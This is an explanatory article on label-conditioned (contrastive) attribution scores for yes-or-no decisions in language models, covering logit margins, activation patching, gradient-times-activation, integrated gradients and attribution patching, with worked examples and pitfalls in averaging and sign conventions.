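# Label-conditioned attribution scores and their pitfalls in yes-or-no model decisions

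## What does it mean to score a model's parts for a yes-or-no answer?

A label-conditioned attribution score estimates how much one internal part of a language model moved a two-way decision towards a named answer, such as "yes". Researchers more often call this contrastive or class-specific attribution. They compute such scores to find out where in a model a decision comes from, especially a wrong one. Yes-or-no decisions suit this work because each depends only on a comparison between two numbers. They are also common in practice, as when language models screen content, pass or fail the work of other models, and sort patients into high and low risk.

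### From text to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a number to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer in terms of a residual stream, a vector that the model keeps and updates for each position in the text.

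The vector starts out as a representation of the token at that position. In each layer, the attention heads first add information from earlier positions in the text, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds what it computes from the vector at that position alone. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, to get one number per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

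Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum as well:

logit("yes") = share of the starting vector + shares of all attention heads + shares of all MLP layers

This is why it makes sense to ask how much one part contributed, but there are two complications. Transformers rescale the vector before the unembedding by a factor that depends on all the parts together, so the shares are well defined only if we treat that factor as fixed. The more serious complication is that a head in an early layer also changes the input of every later layer. Its direct effect is what it adds directly to the output, while its total effect also includes its effects through later layers, and the two can differ a great deal.

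Heads and MLP layers are fairly coarse units. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, has 40 layers with 40 heads each, for a total of 1,600 heads. Each MLP layer contains neurons. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and each output is one neuron's activation. Every neuron adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

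Sparse autoencoders offer another way to divide a model into parts. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes them as separate networks that rebuild a model's activation vector from a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction, and the rebuilt vector is a constant vector plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation. The autoencoders in that study had about 16,000 or 65,000 features for a single layer. Here, "component" means a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a feature.

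### The margin

For a yes-or-no question, the quantity to explain is the margin:

m = logit("yes") − logit("no")

The model prefers "yes" when m is positive and "no" when it is negative. The margin also fixes the probability of "yes" once one ignores every other token. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting medical evidence, computes that probability by applying softmax to the two logits alone. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the "yes" logit gives

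P("yes", given "yes" or "no") = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

which is the logistic function of m. Suppose the logit of "yes" is 12 and the logit of "no" is 10. Then m = 2, the odds are e² or about 7.4 to 1, and the probability of "yes" is 0.88. At m = 0 it is exactly one half.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows that the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities over the full vocabulary, because the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels. This margin doesn't measure how likely the model was to answer the question at all. If "yes" has 6% of the probability, "no" has 2% and other words have the remaining 92%, the probability of "yes" among those two answers is still 75%.

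It is better to score components by their effect on the margin than by their effect on the probability, even though the probability is easier to grasp. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that components add to logits, so a given component can easily shift the margin by a fixed amount, but not the probability. For example, removing a component that contributes 0.5 to the margin lowers the probability of "yes" by about six percentage points when the margin falls from 2 to 1.5, but by less than half a point when it falls from 5 to 4.5.

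Taking the difference also removes whatever the two answers have in common. A component that raises both logits by 3, perhaps because the question calls for a one-word reply, looks important in a score for the "yes" logit alone but adds nothing to the margin. This is why such scores are called "contrastive". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) asks why a language model predicts a target instead of a particular alternative, the foil. In image classification, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) likewise moves from asking "why P?" to explaining the margin between two classes, and *CASE* (2025) seeks a "class-specific" signal because many older methods gave overlapping explanations for different labels. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, study errors by attributing the logit difference between a wrong token and a correct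 one.

### Which tokens count as "yes"

A model's vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "Yes" and "yes", each with and without a leading space. Whoever scores the answer has to choose which of these tokens to read and how to combine them, and the choice can matter more than one would expect.

In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, on 9,000 questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?" The model always answered with the capitalised, space-prefixed "Yes" or "No". A two-token reading that compared the lower-case forms without a space therefore used tokens that the model never produced. On the hardest 3,000 questions, that reading turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers into "yes". Although the model's answers were the same, F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with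 the share of true cases the model caught, came out at 76.08 instead of 82.21. An attribution score computed on the wrong pair of tokens would likewise explain a comparison that did not decide the answer.

The usual remedy is to pool the variants into one score per answer, but there are several ways to pool:

- Jayakumar and Thilak take the highest logit on each side. This matches a model that always outputs its top-ranked token.
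- Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who work with multiple-choice letters, exponentiate the variants' logits, add them up and take the logarithm. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, takes the logarithm of the summed probabilities, which gives the same margin because the softmax denominator cancels again. It also pools across words, counting "Acceptable" together with "Yes".
- Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, average the logits on each side.

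Under each of these rules, the margin m is the pooled score for "yes" minus the pooled score for "no". The rules can disagree even about which answer scores higher. Suppose the logits are 12.0 for "Yes", 10.0 for "yes", 11.9 for "No" and 11.5 for "no". The highest-logit rule gives a margin of +0.1, which favors "yes". Summing the exponentials gives −0.29 and averaging gives −0.7, which both favor "no". Errors tend to occur in close calls like this one, so a study of errors should state its rule.

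*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) observes that in a yes-or-no question, the verdict, the answer word and the printed position of the option all coincide in one token. A component that raises the margin m may therefore carry a judgment that the proposition is true, a general lean towards the word "yes", or a lean towards whichever option came first in the prompt. Even when read correctly, m alone does not distinguish between them.

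### Changing a component and rerunning the model

The most direct way to learn what a component does is to change it and measure the effect. In ablation, the researcher replaces the component's activation with a baseline value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, then reruns the rest of the model and records the new margin.

Activation patching takes the replacement from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the procedure with prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre, and it carries over to a yes-or-no question easily:

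1. Run the model on "Is the Louvre in Rome?" and save its activations. This is the donor run.
2. Run it on "Is the Colosseum in Rome?", which is the base run, but overwrite the output of one head with the saved value.
3. Let all later layers recompute, and read m.

If the swap lowers the margin from +4 to +1, the head carried information that differs between the two questions. Both questions are in English, ask about Rome and call for a yes or a no, so components that handle only these shared features produce similar outputs in both runs, and swapping them changes little. Ablation lacks this control because zeroing a head disrupts everything the head was doing, whether or not it was relevant.

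The result of an ablation is the removal effect:

removal effect = margin before ablation − margin after ablation

A positive value means that the component supported "yes". If m is 2 with the component and 0.5 without it, the removal effect is +1.5 and the answer is still "yes"; the answer would flip only if the effect were larger than 2. This is a total effect because the later layers run again. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, uses the same subtraction to measure attention heads in a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records, and Ahmad and colleagues use it for true-or-false verdicts. But Saha Roy measures the margin towards the token the model wrote, and Ahmad and colleagues measure it towards the correct verdict, so a positive effect in those papers is not necessarily support for "yes".

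The trouble with ablation is the cost. Saha Roy examined 2,064 choices of a code's first letter alone, and testing all 1,600 heads separately on each would take more than three million altered runs. This is where gradients come in. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3. Raise it to 3.001, and suppose the margin rises by 0.002. The gradient of the margin with respect to that neuron is then 2, meaning two units of margin per unit of activation, for small changes. A standard algorithm, backpropagation, works out this rate for every activation in the model in a single backward pass, with no need to nudge anything. (A head's output is a vector, so it has one gradient for each entry.)

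A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but removing a component is a large change. Gradient-times-activation, integrated gradients and attribution patching are three ways to use gradients to estimate the effect of removal. After finding a gradient-based estimate only moderately faithful to the exact effects, Saha Roy used it to shortlist heads and then ablated those heads.

### Right and wrong answers

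Each yes-or-no question has a correct label from the dataset and a predicted label given by the sign of m, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are from Jayakumar and Thilak's hardest 3,000 questions, half of which have "yes" as the correct answer.

| Outcome | Correct label | Predicted label | Sign of m | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes (true positive) | yes | yes | + | 1,174 |
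| Correct no (true negative) | no | no | − | 1,318 |
| False positive | no | yes | + | 182 |
| False negative | yes | no | − | 326 |

The two labels agree on 2,492 questions and differ on 508. A study of errors is about exactly those 508 questions, and for them "towards the label" means opposite things depending on which label is meant.

It is also risky to average scores over both kinds of error. A component that adds 1 to the margin on every question helps to produce false positives and works against false negatives, so its average over all errors depends on the proportion of each. One kind of error may also be more harmful than the other. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had models classify patients' diabetes risk as high or low. In that task, a false negative leaves a patient's diabetes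 unflagged, while a false positive causes an unnecessary alert.

### Two questions about the scores

Even a simple score may not predict what ablation would do. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied another two-way choice, between a plus and a minus sign in mathematical answers, and ranked the attention heads of Qwen-2.5-72B by their direct contribution to the wrong sign. The top head contributed 0.36 logits, against an average lead of 5.19 for the wrong sign over 147 errors. Replacing a single head with its average value never changed the lead by more than 0.17, and the most effective of these ablations corrected no answers. Direct contribution is not a gradient-based score, but it serves the same purpose, so a gradient-based ranking needs to be checked by ablation too.

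A component that scores high on wrong answers may not have caused them, even if it predicts them accurately. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder features predicted errors in multiple-choice questions, but changing those features rarely corrected a wrong answer. A component can also score high both when the model is wrong and when it is right. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) scored the heads of a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack a language model. They sorted the scores into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. In all four groups, the same last-layer head ranked first among those pushing towards "injection".

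## How are gradient-times-activation, integrated gradients and attribution patching computed?

All three scores rest on one approximation, which treats the margin as a straight-line function of an activation. Take a component whose activation on the current input is a, and suppose we want to know what would happen if it were a′ instead. Let the later layers respond as they normally would, and write g for the gradient of the margin with respect to this activation, measured at a. The first-order Taylor expansion of the margin is then

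m(a′) ≈ m(a) + g · (a′ − a)

For a neuron, the dot is ordinary multiplication. For an attention head, whose output is a vector, it means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Rearranging gives an estimate of the removal effect:

m(a) − m(a′) ≈ g · (a − a′)

The estimate is exact if the margin is linear between a and a′. Otherwise it leaves out the curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as a term that grows with the square of the change, plus a remainder, so for small changes, halving the change cuts the error to about a quarter.

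The three methods differ in how they choose a′ and where they measure the gradient. Gradient-times-activation sets a′ to zero. Attribution patching takes a′ from another run of the model. Integrated gradients works with any a′, but replaces the single gradient with the average of gradients measured at many points between a′ and a.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient alone measures how sensitive the margin is to small changes in a component, not how much the component contributed. If a neuron has a gradient of 5 and an activation of 0, the margin is very sensitive to it, but setting it to zero would change nothing. The margin is fifty times less sensitive to a neuron with a gradient of 0.1 and an activation of 40, yet setting that neuron to zero would lower the margin by about 4.

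Gradients also depend on the arbitrary scale of activations. If we made one neuron's activation ten times smaller and its outgoing weights ten times larger, the model would give the same answers, but the neuron's gradient would be ten times larger. The gradient multiplied by the activation would stay the same, and that product is in units of margin.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes methods that measure the response to infinitesimally small changes from methods that divide up the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at a baseline. All three scores are of the second kind, which is why each multiplies a gradient by a difference between two activations.

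### A worked example

A toy model with three components is enough to show the three scores disagreeing. Its margin is

m = 4·min(1, a1 + a2) − a3 − 1

where min(1, a1 + a2) is the smaller of 1 and a1 + a2. The first two components support "yes", but only up to a cap: once their sum reaches 1, more of either adds nothing. The third component supports "no", and the −1 at the end is a constant lean towards "no". The components don't affect each other.

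On the question we want to explain, a1 = 1, a2 = 1 and a3 = 2. The margin is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so the model outputs "yes". The correct answer is "no", which makes this a false positive.

At these values a1 + a2 is 2, well past the cap, so a small change in a1 or a2 doesn't affect the margin. A small increase in a3 lowers the margin by the same amount. The gradient is therefore 0 for a1 and a2, and −1 for a3.

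### Gradient-times-activation

With a′ = 0, the estimated removal effect becomes

score = g · a

The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the model on the question and save every activation.
2. Compute m and backpropagate from it.
3. Multiply each activation by its gradient, and add up the products over the entries of each component.

This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many components there are.

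The idea of multiplying gradients by inputs comes from linear models, where people have long multiplied each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe gradients as the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through a network by fixed rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, report that one version of this method, without its adjustments for numerical stability, matches gradient times input up to a scaling factor.

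One backward pass is enough for a two-way answer because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. A component's score for the margin m is therefore its score for the "yes" logit minus its score for the "no" logit, and backpropagating from m computes this difference directly. The same is true of attribution patching and integrated gradients.

Scores can be added within a layer, but not across layers. Nanda explains this in *Attribution Patching* for the method he introduced, and the same reasoning applies to gradient-times-activation. The score of a whole attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. But adding the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 would count part of the effect twice, because the gradient for the earlier head already includes its effect through the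 later one.

In the worked example, gradient-times-activation gives 0 × 1 = 0 for the first component, 0 × 1 = 0 for the second and −1 × 2 = −2 for the third. Neither of the components that support "yes" gets any credit for the "yes" answer.

### Keeping only the direct path

The gradient in these formulas covers every route from a component to the output, so the scores estimate total effects. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect. To compute it for an attention head:

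1. Take the vector that the head added to the residual stream at the last position, where the model produces its answer.
2. Rescale that vector exactly as the model rescaled the final residual vector on this input.
3. Take the dot product with the unembedding column for "yes" minus the column for "no".

This is gradient-times-activation with every later layer blocked, so that the gradient flows only directly from the output to the component. With the rescaling held fixed, that path is linear, so the first-order estimate gives the direct effect exactly. It needs no backward pass, because the gradient for every component is the same rescaled difference between the two columns.

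Holding the rescaling fixed matters because gradient-times-activation for the whole final residual vector would otherwise be zero. If we doubled that vector, the model's rescaling would cancel the doubling and the logits would stay the same, so the margin has zero slope in the vector's direction. The zero score would suggest that the vector contributes nothing to the answer, even though it determines the answer.

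Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the margin directly, and a later MLP layer reads the head's output and subtracts 0.4 in response. Direct logit attribution gives the head 0.5, while gradient-times-activation gives it about 0.1, provided the MLP layer behaves roughly linearly. Both numbers are right, but only the second estimates the effect of ablating the head. Direct logit attribution also gives a score of exactly zero to a head that works at an earlier position in the prompt and influences the answer only because later heads copy its output forward. The ranking of Qwen-2.5-72B's heads by direct contribution to a wrong sign, described earlier, therefore missed heads of this kind.

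### Attribution patching

Zero is a strange value for many activations, and activation patching avoids it. Attribution patching estimates the result:

score = g(base) · (a(donor) − a(base))

The steps are:

1. Run the model on the donor question and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base question, save those activations too, and backpropagate from m.
3. For each component, subtract the base activation from the donor activation and take the dot product with the gradient from the base run.

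That makes two forward passes and one backward pass for every component in the model together.

Nanda began this work at the AI company Anthropic and credits much of it to his teammates Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trace the use of a first-order expansion for this purpose to papers from 2016 and 2017. Nanda added the link to activation patching in order to reduce the compute required. Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every component at every position. GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small language model, has 1,200 heads, so a prompt of 100 tokens requires 120,000 passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes, or roughly 30,000 times less. The difference is even larger for neurons. Kramár and colleagues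 count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind.

Nanda presented attribution patching as an "exploratory, hypothesis-generating technique". One use he suggests is checking the highest-scoring components by activation patching. Missing an important component is then worse than flagging an unimportant one, because the check will catch a wrongly flagged component but is never run on a missed one. Kramár and colleagues turned this into a procedure that sorts the components by the absolute size of their scores, then patches them exactly from the top down. Saha Roy's shortlist of heads for ablation followed the same logic.

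Papers differ in the order of the subtraction. Donor minus base predicts how the margin will change when the donor activation goes in, so a positive score means that the swap would push towards "yes". This is the opposite sign to a removal effect. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the donor value from the base value, so a positive score there means that the component's own activation supported the base answer. The same component on the same pair of questions would score, for example, +1.5 under one convention and −1.5 under the other.

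The other convention is the choice of base run, which is the run that receives the activations and supplies the gradient. Nanda mostly took activations from a prompt with the behavior of interest (the "clean" prompt) and put them into a slightly altered one (the "corrupted" prompt), so his gradient comes from the altered prompt. Kramár and colleagues did the reverse. Swapping the roles flips the sign of the activation difference and can also change the gradient, because it comes from a different run.

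Gradient-times-activation is, apart from the sign, the special case in which the donor activation is zero. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) subtracts one run's activations from the other's when there is a pair of inputs. When there is only a single input, it uses zero as the donor activation, so the score is minus the gradient times the activation.

For the worked example we need a donor run. Suppose the model answers "no" to a similar question, with activations of 0, 0.5 and 2. The margin there is 4 × 0.5 − 2 − 1 = −1. Taking the "yes" run as the base:

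| Component | Base value | Donor value | Donor − base | Gradient at base | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Every component scores zero, although the margin differs by 2 between the two runs and the model gives opposite answers.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs, such as pixels or words. In one test, they applied it to a model that sorted questions by the type of answer required, and found that the model was treating the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The formula works equally well for internal activations. For component i, it is

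score(i) = (a(i) − a′(i)) × average of ∂m/∂a(i) along the straight line from a′ to a

Here a and a′ are the actual and baseline activations of all the components being scored, and ∂m/∂a(i) is the gradient with respect to component i. A point on the line is a′ + t(a − a′), where t runs from 0 to 1. The average is an integral over t.

In return for the extra work, the scores gain completeness: they add up to the margin at the input minus the margin at the baseline. The proof takes one line, in which the sums run over the components:

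Σ score(i) = ∫₀¹ Σ (a(i) − a′(i)) · ∂m/∂a(i) dt = ∫₀¹ (d/dt) m(a′ + t(a − a′)) dt = m(a) − m(a′)

The middle step uses the chain rule, and the last uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. The margin has to be continuous and may have a few kinks, but its gradient can't be undefined along a whole stretch of the line.

With a baseline of zero, the activations in the worked example are t, t and 2t along the line. The first two sum to 2t, which reaches the cap at t = 0.5. The gradient for a1 is therefore 4 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, which averages to 2. Multiplying by the change in a1, which is 1, gives a score of 2, and a2 has the same score. The gradient for a3 is −1 along the whole line, and a3 changes by 2, so its score is −2. The three scores sum to 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. The margin at zero is −1, so m(a) − m(0) = 1 − (−1) = 2, as completeness requires. The gradient-times-activation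 scores (0, 0 and −2) sum to −2, which has the right size but the wrong sign.

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 2 is then 2 units out of a known total. Without it, one can rank the components but can't say what share of the margin each accounts for.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Integrating gradients along any path from baseline to input satisfies completeness, and different paths can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line partly because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values, as a1 and a2 do here. In one of their examples, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from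 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Along the straight line, the first input is always the smaller one, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the different orders in which the inputs can be switched on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

### How many steps?

In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at K evenly spaced points on the line and multiplying the average by the difference in activation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. Completeness requires the scores to add up to m(a) − m(a′), so if they don't, K is too low.

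One version of the integrated gradients sum uses points at t = 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1.

| Steps | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Sum (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −2 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 1.92 | 1.92 | −2 | 1.84 |
| 41 | 1.95 | 1.95 | −2 | 1.90 |

With one step, integrated gradients uses only the gradient at the actual activations, so the result is gradient-times-activation. It takes about 40 steps to come within 5%.

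Studies of language models often use far fewer steps. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used five in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They were looking for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that can reproduce a model's behavior on a task alone, and any number of steps above two gave circuits of similar quality. They suggest this may be because their baseline was a similar sentence, which is much closer to the input than a black image is to a photograph, or because picking out a good circuit may not require accurate scores. They also tried averaging two gradients, one from each end of the line, and the five-step version beat this on only one of six tasks. Someone who wants to read the scores as shares of the margin has more reason to run the completeness test and add steps.

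With few steps, the scores also depend on which end of the line the sum includes. Hanna and colleagues place their points as Sundararajan and colleagues do, so one step uses the gradient at the original input and reproduces attribution patching. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that the one-step version in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard test for such methods, uses the gradient at the other input. The two versions would give different scores under the same name. The formula that Marks and colleagues print adds up ten gradients without dividing by ten, which leaves the ranking of components unchanged but makes the scores ten times too large to satisfy completeness.

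### Which activations move?

When the inputs are pixels, we can move them all along the line together. Components inside a model are harder because later ones depend on earlier ones. If we set the outputs of layers 7 and 8 to chosen values in the same run, layer 8's output no longer depends on layer 7's, so the scores for layer 7 omit any effect it would have had through layer 8. Hanna and colleagues identify this problem in one published implementation. Three methods avoid it, and they compute different quantities.

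- **Move one component at a time.** There is then only one score, and completeness makes it equal to the exact effect of replacing that component. Zhang and Wang use this version as a standard of accuracy for other estimates. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, ten steps per head means 10,240 backward passes for each prompt, or about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task. Patching every head directly would take only 1,024 forward passes and give the same quantity without approximation, so this version has little use outside such comparisons.
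- **Move one layer at a time.** Marks and colleagues move together all the components that don't depend on one another, with ten steps for each group. Completeness then holds within the group: its scores sum to the margin minus the margin with the whole group at its baseline.
- **Move the input.** Hanna and colleagues blend the numerical representations of the two input texts, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients at every connection inside it. They then multiply by the difference between the two original runs. A single set of runs covers the whole model, but internal activations don't follow a straight line as the input changes, so completeness no longer holds for the internal scores.

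A claim that "integrated gradients" found a component important is therefore incomplete unless it also says what moved.

### Cost

The table gives the cost of scoring every component for one question, or one pair of questions, with K steps for integrated gradients.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient-times-activation | 1 | 1 |
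| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the input | K + 1 | K |
| Integrated gradients, one layer at a time | about K per layer | K per layer |
| Activation patching | 2, plus 1 per component | 0 |

Whether integrated gradients saves compute over exact patching depends on how small the components are. Qwen3-14B has 1,600 heads across 40 layers. Ten steps per layer require 400 forward and 400 backward passes, which take about as much compute as 1,200 forward passes. Patching every head exactly takes 1,600 forward passes, only a third more, and the result needs no checking. For a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features in a single layer, exact patching takes about 16,000 forward passes, while ten steps of integrated gradients take about as much compute as 30.

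## What does a positive or negative score mean?

With the margin m as the target, a positive score means that a component moved the decision towards "yes", and a negative score means that it moved it towards "no". For "no", the target is logit("no") − logit("yes") = −m. The gradient of −m is minus the gradient of m, so all three gradient-based scores keep their size and change sign, as does the removal effect. In the worked example, integrated gradients gave the three components 2, 2 and −2 for "yes", so it gives them −2, −2 and 2 for "no".

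Conditioning on a label adds no information for a single question, but it matters when someone averages scores over many questions or discards all the positive or all the negative scores.

### Averages over many questions

A label-conditioned score is the raw score (positive towards "yes") multiplied by +1 on questions whose label is "yes" and by −1 on questions whose label is "no". For example, one component, B, might add 1 to the margin on every question, while another, T, might move the margin by 1 towards the correct answer. T's raw score would then be +1 when "yes" is correct and −1 when "no" is correct.

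| Data and convention | Average for B | Average for T |
|---|---|---|
| 50% "yes", raw | 1 | 0 |
| 50% "yes", towards the correct label | 0 | 1 |
| 80% "yes", raw | 1 | 0.6 |
| 80% "yes", towards the correct label | 0.6 | 1 |

On balanced data, each convention detects only one of the two components. On the unbalanced data, both conventions detect both components, because a constant push towards "yes" favors the correct answer on 80% of the questions. If p is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", the smaller number in each row is 2p − 1. A component may therefore have a high average towards the correct label only because it favors the more common answer.

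The remedy is to average the raw scores separately over questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct. Half the sum of the two averages measures the component's constant lean toward one answer, and half their difference measures how far it follows the correct answer. B averages 1 on both kinds of question, so its lean is 1 and its half-difference is 0. T averages 1 when "yes" is correct and −1 when "no" is correct, so its lean is 0 and its half-difference is 1. These results don't depend on p.

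This is worth doing even with a balanced dataset, because the errors are seldom balanced. In Jayakumar and Thilak's balanced set of 3,000 image questions, 326 of the 508 errors were false negatives. Over the errors alone, B would average 0.28 towards the correct answer, even though it contains no information about which answer is correct.

### Dropping the sign

Another way to stop scores from cancelling is to average their absolute values. Kramár and colleagues do this when they average attribution patching over many prompts, so that a component with large effects in both directions keeps a high score. This is sensible for a shortlist that someone will check by exact patching, but the ranking only shows which components affect the margin, not which answer they favor. B and T both average 1 in absolute value, and so does a component that pushes by 1 in a random direction on each question.

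Cancellation happens in real data. In one analysis in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), activation patching had a positive effect on 27 examples and a negative effect on 55. An average over all 82 would hide most of this. The analysis instead tested whether attribution could predict the direction of the effect on each example. The paper says this test was chosen after the average effect had failed to show the expected pattern, and the new test addresses a different question.

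Whether to keep the negative components depends on what one wants to explain. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" with a margin of 3, made up of +5 from some components and −2 from others. The components that contribute +5 are enough to explain what supports the wrong answer, but explaining why the margin is 3 also requires the components that contribute −2. *MIB* (2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has a separate measure for each purpose. Both start from the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers. In this example, assuming the margin is zero when everything is ablated, a circuit of only the supporting components recovers 5/3, or 167%. Under one measure, this high share improves the circuit's score. Under the other, it worsens the score because it is 67 percentage points away from the full model's 100%.

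*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that researchers build circuits for the second measure by ranking components by the absolute value of their scores. A method that correctly finds strong negative components therefore puts them into small circuits, where they lower the recovered share and make the method look worse.

Removing only the highest positive scores causes a different problem. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) studies a test for image classifiers that removes the highest-scoring pixels and retrains the model. If the scores are good, accuracy should drop. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 97% after removing pixels ranked by integrated gradients and 79% after removing pixels at random. Accuracy stayed high because the strongly negative pixels remained,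 and they were informative too. For example, the negative pixels of a "7" could form a "1". In a yes-or-no decision, components that push towards "no" also carry information about the question, and a list of the top positive scores omits them.

### Correct label or predicted label?

A third component, C, shows why it matters which label a score is conditioned on. It adds 1 to whichever answer the rest of the model already favors, so it makes the model more confident but never changes an answer. The table gives the raw scores of all three components.

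| Outcome | B | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Correct no | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| False positive | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| False negative | +1 | +1 | −1 |

On correct "yes" answers, the three components look the same. On false positives, B and C look the same, although removing C would not correct the errors. On false negatives, B and T look the same. Relabelling cannot distinguish components within a single row because it multiplies every score in the row by the same number. Telling them apart requires comparing scores across outcomes.

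Pooling the outcomes hides these differences again. With the counts from Jayakumar and Thilak's 3,000 questions, T would average 0.66 towards the predicted label and appear to support the model's answers strongly, although it opposed the answer in all 508 errors. Likewise, if scores were conditioned on the correct label, C would average 0.66 towards the correct answer, although it supported the wrong answer in every error. Scores towards the predicted label also tend to be positive because the model predicts the answer that its components favor on balance.

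Some classifiers have just one output, a logit z for the positive class, and answer "yes" when z is above zero. Here z serves as the margin, so its gradient always points towards "yes". In *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024) wanted to map which regions of a photograph supported the predicted class, so they used the absolute value of z as the target. This flips the gradient's sign when the prediction is "no". For a method that keeps negative values, the flip would only reverse the signs of the scores. But some mapping methods set negative values to zero, so a map for "yes" would erase the evidence for "no".

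Zhang and colleagues applied this to a classifier that judges 40 attributes of faces, such as whether a person is wearing heavy makeup. When one answer was much more common in the training data, the maps for that answer often showed nothing, or only the corners of the image. They concluded that the classifier was relying on a constant term, with little input from the face. The −1 in the worked example is such a constant. When a model answers "no" by default, it may have no component with a large score towards "no". The maps average over all images with the same prediction, right or wrong, so they can't show whether errors look different.

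Reward models rate a text with a single number and have no second class, so the software library *reward-lens* (2026) compares two texts. It computes each component's contribution to the rating of a preferred text and to the rating of a less preferred one, and uses the difference as the component's score. A positive score means that the component favored the preferred text relative to the other. It does not show whether the component raised or lowered either rating.

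### Which logit moved?

The margin leaves out whatever a component adds to both answers, but it has a blind spot of its own. A score of +2 on the margin could come from any of these changes:

| Change in logit("yes") | Change in logit("no") | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |
| +5 | +3 | +2 |
| −1 | −3 | +2 |

These may be quite different mechanisms. The last row is the most worrying, because simply damaging the model can produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that indiscriminately breaks the model tends to even out its preferences. If the model strongly preferred the wrong answer, that answer's logit tends to fall the most. Suppose the logits are 8 for "yes" and 12 for "no", and a patch lowers them to 7 and 8. The margin rises from −4 to −1, so the component seems to support "yes", although the patch lowered both logits.

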